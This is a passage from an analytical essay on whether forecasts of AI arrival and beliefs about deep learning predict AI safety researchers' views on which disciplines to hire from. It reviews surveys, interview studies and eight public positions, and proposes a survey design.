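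Alignment research is particularly hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, on which experts may disagree. Judging whether a safety test provides any evidence about a much more capable AI is a fuzzy task, and human judgment on such questions may be systematically wrong. If an AI were trained to produce research that people approve of, the errors left in its work would then mostly be ones that people fail to notice. In many sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed them.

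Specialists may not be much better at this kind of judgment than other people. The paper's suggestions include methods from forecasting and safety engineering for combining correlated evidence, and experiments on how to organise teams of people and AI agents. The case for hiring outsiders is stronger for such judgments than for routine experiments, although nobody has shown that outsiders would catch the errors specialists miss.

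Mathematics is different again, because AI could automate the outsiders' own work. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says he now expects AI to begin automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics. He thinks this could greatly speed up AI progress within a year or two, yet he leads an organisation that works on a theoretical backup plan for alignment. A computer can check a formal proof, so a complexity theorist who spends most of the day proving theorems may become as easy to replace as a programmer. Choosing a theorem whose assumptions fit a real AI system would still be difficult. The assumptions of the theorem about linear contracts, for example, do not fit a capable AI agent, even if its proof is correct.

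If AI agents write the code, a trained outsider might also start contributing after one year instead of three. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, that would raise the chance of being in time from 68% to 90%, the same as a specialist's. But an outsider who relies on agents may not notice when an experiment is badly designed, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues produced thorough papers built on unsuitable data. A funder who hires such outsiders should also pay an experienced specialist to check their experiments.

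## Whether beliefs about timelines predict views on staffing

If the argument in five premises describes how people think, those who expect transformative AI soon should want more machine-learning specialists, while those who expect it later, or expect it to be built by methods other than deep learning, should want more people from other disciplines. There is little evidence for or against this prediction. None of the surveys and interview studies discussed below asked the same people both when they expect AI to arrive and which disciplines they would hire from. The public positions of well-known researchers and organisations fit the prediction in about half of the cases, and even then something other than their forecasts could explain the fit.

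### A survey of safety leaders

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 its organisers surveyed those about to attend, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition included physical jobs.

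The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into particular risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, but those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing the prediction, but the question was about how much to spend on a risk, not whom to hire. Someone who wants more work on misalignment may want philosophers to do it, and someone who wants less may still prefer machine-learning specialists. Some respondents may not have had research in mind. They could name up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% named technical safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three at random, 21% would have named it.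 The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

People with short timelines may also want more spent on misalignment because they consider AI more dangerous. Respondents who expected earlier dates tended to see a higher risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01, so there may be no relationship.

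The wording was also a problem. A critic who commented on the results guessed that some people had voted to expand everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget in which more for one risk means less for another. If so, the average is hard to interpret.

### Who was at the summit

The same critic objected more strongly to the choice of invitees. The critic wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and then reported that the leaders of the field agreed. The critic thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed five groups outside the cluster, including the people around MIRI, academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about half of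 the five groups were decently represented.

The organisers replied that a meeting about existential risk will naturally attract people with similar views. They had recommended some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. They thought many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos, though they lacked full data on this. The reply answers the complaint about the memos fairly well, but selection remains a problem. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career in AI safety, so few of them would be at such a meeting.

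A survey can detect whether timelines affect views on staffing only if respondents' timelines differ. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120, by one reader's estimate. The definitions differ, but the summit's range of 2031 to 2036 is much narrower, and almost everyone in its "later" group would count as having short timelines elsewhere.

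Suppose that forecasts and staffing views have a correlation of R among AI researchers in general, and that forecasts at the summit are only a fraction u as spread out. If the attendees differ from other researchers only in their forecasts, the correlation among them will be

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

With R = 0.5 and u = 0.25, r is only 0.14. Among 59 people, a correlation must reach about 0.26 to be clearly different from zero. So even if the organisers had asked about disciplines, they could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship.

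### Surveys of researchers and interviews with employers

Beliefs about AI timelines and methods vary with people's jobs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5.

| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
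| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

Safety researchers were both the most confident in today's methods and the least inclined to dismiss AGI as distant. The gap in confidence between them and academics is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, probably only seven safety researchers answered, since all their average scores are multiples of one seventh, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

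Field did not ask about staffing, and on timelines he asked when people *should* build AGI, not when respondents expected it. All his respondents had some background in machine learning or had published research in AI. The table therefore compares people in different jobs, and can't show how a neuroscientist or an economist would have answered.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate research topics from a list of 105 for importance, and for whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Of the 43 who gave their field, 84% named machine learning or computer science, which leaves too few from other fields to compare them with. The survey does not seem to have included a question about timelines, but the two-year limit has much the same effect as a short deadline. Even someone who expects AI in 2050 has to give a low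 rating for progress to a project that needs five years, so a rater's forecast can't be inferred from a low rating for slow research.

The ratings don't follow the boundary between machine learning and other disciplines. Managing conflicts between different values, a topic close to philosophy, came tenth. Every topic on interactions among several AI systems, where economists could help, came in the top 30. Theoretical questions about deep learning took the three lowest places. Only three or four people rated many of these topics, so their exact places mean little. O'Brien and colleagues left out all four topics on systems other than language models, including brain emulation, because too few people rated them, so the results can't show what experts would prioritise if the method of building AI changed.

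In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is an online pseudonym) interviewed 31 researchers, funders and leaders of organisations for MATS about staffing needs. The interviewers distinguished Iterators, who run experiments quickly, from Connectors, who develop new research directions, and Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning. Few organisations wanted Connectors, who often take a long time to produce anything useful. Academics valued Connectors more highly. They also treat the transformer as one of several viable approaches to AI.

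So the employers most committed to one method wanted fast experimenters, while those who considered several methods were more open to new ideas. This fits premises 3 and 4, but it concerns styles of work rather than disciplines. Yams and colleagues class Paul Christiano as a Connector and Chris Olah as an Iterator, though both have spent years working on neural networks.

The preference for Iterators may also be unrelated to timelines. One reader suggested that it made most sense if timelines are short, since each extra person on the same research direction adds less. One author replied that it probably held for long timelines too, because teams had such a backlog of experiments that each research agenda could take on more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money.

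By the end of 2025, employers expected their needs to change. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who still mostly wanted Iterators. But a majority of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, because AI would take over much of the routine experimental work. In this case, expecting fast progress makes employers less keen on fast experimenters, the opposite of the simple prediction.

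Short timelines have also not stopped the field from seeking people from other disciplines. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, which draws on 25 interviews, reports that the field has been calling for newcomers, including people from other domains, for at least a year. However, some of that demand may be for managers and policy staff.

### Eight positions compared

A rougher test uses only public statements and hiring decisions. The table gives these for eight people and organisations.

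| | Timeline | Today's methods | Staffing view or practice | Training or line of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Median 2038 | Expects major changes in core technologies by 2035 | Wants some people on slow work, such as new fields and PhDs | Philosophy |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years | 65% that language models scale to AGI, if it comes before 2035 | Wants most talent aimed at early arrival; no stated view on disciplines | AI safety research |
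| Steven Byrnes | Doubts that AI will arrive within five years | Expects a brain-like method to replace them | Studies the brain's rewards; wants the field to hedge | Physics |
| Vladimir Nesov | His argument does not need one | No stated view | Defends slow theory that AI could finish | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's safety team | Finds arrival by 2030 plausible | Expects them to last | Concentrates on measures that suit current systems | Mainly machine learning |
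| MIRI | No single date, but expects research to be too slow | Some researchers thought them impossible to align without deeper theory | Employed mathematicians; has put policy first since 2024 | Mathematics, computer science |
| PIBBSS | No stated forecast | No stated view; several fellows study neural networks | Recruits from other disciplines | Many fields |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | No stated forecast | Funds theory and experiments on current systems | Funds mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as machine learning | Many fields |

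Short timelines can change what researchers do without changing whom their employer hires. In late 2025 DeepMind's interpretability group, which studies what happens inside neural networks, announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks in full toward practical safety problems on which it can measure progress with current models. This shift makes sense for people who expect short timelines. But the group did not switch disciplines, and its leader, Neel Nanda, studied mathematics.

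Four of the eight cases fit the prediction when sorted by expected arrival date. Greenblatt and DeepMind take early arrival seriously and favour work that pays off soon, while Ord and Byrnes expect more time and favour slower work. The same four fit when sorted by expected method. Greenblatt and DeepMind mostly expect today's methods to continue, and Ord and Byrnes expect large changes. Because the two beliefs go together in all four cases, these cases can't show which belief matters more.

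Greenblatt and Ord argue mainly from when they expect advanced AI to arrive, while Byrnes argues from how he expects it to work, which explains why he studies the brain in particular. He would have the same reason to study it if he expected brain-like AI in six years rather than 20. Beliefs about timelines therefore seem to explain how slow a project someone will accept, and beliefs about the method seem to explain which subject they choose.

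The other cases are exceptions. MIRI decided that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, but it turned to policy instead of hiring machine-learning specialists. PIBBSS and the Alignment Project recruit outsiders who often work on today's neural networks, so neither needs to expect a change of method. Nesov's defence of slow theory does not depend on timelines, and Christiano, who is not in the table, works on theory despite expecting fast progress.

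Whether people think the field already has the right approaches may predict their views on staffing better than their forecasts about AI timelines or the stability of deep learning. The Alignment Project's backers, Byrnes and some of MIRI's researchers have all doubted that it does, while DeepMind's plan builds on existing methods. But it is easy to find a pattern in eight cases after looking at them, so this idea needs to be tested on other people.

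### Other reasons why the beliefs may go together

A researcher's professional background could shape both their timelines and their views on staffing. Someone who has spent ten years improving language models has watched them progress and may expect them to reach AGI soon. The same person knows what another machine-learning specialist could contribute but has only a vague idea of what an economist would do. This person would combine short timelines with a preference for machine-learning specialists even if neither belief influenced the other.

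Some evidence suggests that people's careers affect their beliefs, but it does not cover beliefs about staffing. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that AI researchers with at most five years' experience tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. But a person's degree does not determine what they believe, as Byrnes's move from physics to neuroscience shows.

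People may also adopt the timeline that suits the work they already do, as one of Nesov's critics suspected theorists of doing. If this fully explained the link between timelines and views on staffing, people would rarely change their work because of a forecast, but MIRI did so when it turned to policy. We can't tell from one organisation how common such changes are, and people who adjusted their forecasts to keep their jobs would not announce it.

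Forecasts also spread from person to person. Greenblatt says his probabilities come from talking to many people, and that he finds it hard to separate his own judgment from deference to theirs. Colleagues who talk every day may share both a forecast and an opinion about hiring. In that case, 59 answers from a close community contain much less information than 59 independent ones.

Finally, employers may select for both beliefs. MATS Research found that senior researchers have little time to supervise newcomers, so organisations rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trust. This favours people already in the same circles. *Big Picture AI Safety*, another set of interviews, lists insularity among the most common complaints about the AI safety movement.

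Hiring alone can create a link between timelines and discipline that does not exist among applicants. Suppose that 200 machine-learning specialists and 200 outsiders apply to an organisation that studies current models. Half of the specialists and half of the outsiders have short timelines, and the rest have long ones. The organisation hires 60 of the specialists with short timelines and 20 people from each of the other three groups.

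| | Specialists | Outsiders | Share of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with short timelines | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Applicants with long timelines | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Staff with short timelines | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Staff with long timelines | 20 | 20 | 50% |

If everyone prefers colleagues with the same training as their own, a survey of the staff will show that people with short timelines are more likely to want specialists, even though nobody's forecast has affected their opinion about hiring. The problem is worse in a survey of people at a summit for leaders, because each of them has been selected many times.

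### A survey that could separate the explanations

A better survey would include academics and funders as well as alignment researchers, and people from every discipline in the dispute. It could use these questions:

1. By what year is there a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress?
2. If such AI arrives before 2031, how likely is it that much of today's alignment work will not apply to it? What if it arrives between 2031 and 2040, or later?
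3. You have 100 research posts, all at the same cost. How many would you give to machine learning, neuroscience, economics, mathematics, philosophy and other fields?
4. How would you fill the posts if you knew that AI would arrive in 2030, built as it is now? What if it arrived in 2030 with a new method, in 2045 built as now, or in 2045 with a new method?
5. How many years would a trained person from each field need to produce a result that developers can use?
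6. How likely is it that the approaches the field already has will be enough?
7. What did you study, what jobs have you had, and what was your forecast when you took each one?
8. If you hire or fund researchers, what were the last five trained in?

Question 3 fixes the number of posts, which avoids the ambiguity in the summit survey. Half of the respondents should answer question 3 before the questions about forecasts, because people who have just given a date may feel they ought to hire accordingly. The four scenarios should appear in random order.

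Each person's answers to questions 3 and 4 can be checked against each other. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that AI comes early by today's methods and a 20% chance that it comes late by a new one. They would give outsiders 5 posts in the first case and 60 in the second. The weighted average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16 posts. Diminishing returns make this only a rough guide, but if the person's answer to question 3 was 40, something besides the forecast must be affecting it.

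Using the scenarios is also more practical than trying to change people's forecasts and seeing whether their views on staffing change too. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four passages, ranging from a vivid account of fast AI progress to an ordinary magazine article that did not mention AGI, and their opinions hardly changed.

Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Expected result |
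|---|---|
| Forecasts influence staffing views | Allocations differ greatly between scenarios, and people with the same training but different forecasts fill the posts differently |
| Training shapes both | The link mostly disappears among people with the same training |
| People adopt forecasts that suit their work | Forecasts change after people change jobs, not before |
| Employers select for both | The link is strong among staff and weak among all applicants |

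Several of these explanations may be true at once, and a single questionnaire could not separate them all. To find out whether the forecast or the job changes first, the organisers would have to ask the same people again after a year or two, because people remember their old forecasts badly. To detect selection by employers, they would also have to survey rejected applicants. The Alignment Project alone turned down hundreds, so they are easy to find if funders are willing to contact them.

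People's answers to the scenarios could still differ from what they do. Someone may agree that the case for hiring outsiders is stronger if advanced AI arrives late, yet go on hiring former colleagues. Question 8 would reveal this, at least for respondents who make hiring decisions.

The survey would have to be much larger than the one at the summit. If answers to each scenario have a standard deviation of about 20 posts, the organisers would need about 63 people per scenario, or roughly 250 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 posts between two scenarios. This assumes they use only each person's answer to the first scenario they see, so that earlier answers can't influence it. Field's survey and the one by O'Brien and colleagues both had response rates of about 10%, so the organisers would have to invite about 2,500 people. They might need fewer invitations if they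 paid respondents, as O'Brien's team is considering for its next survey.
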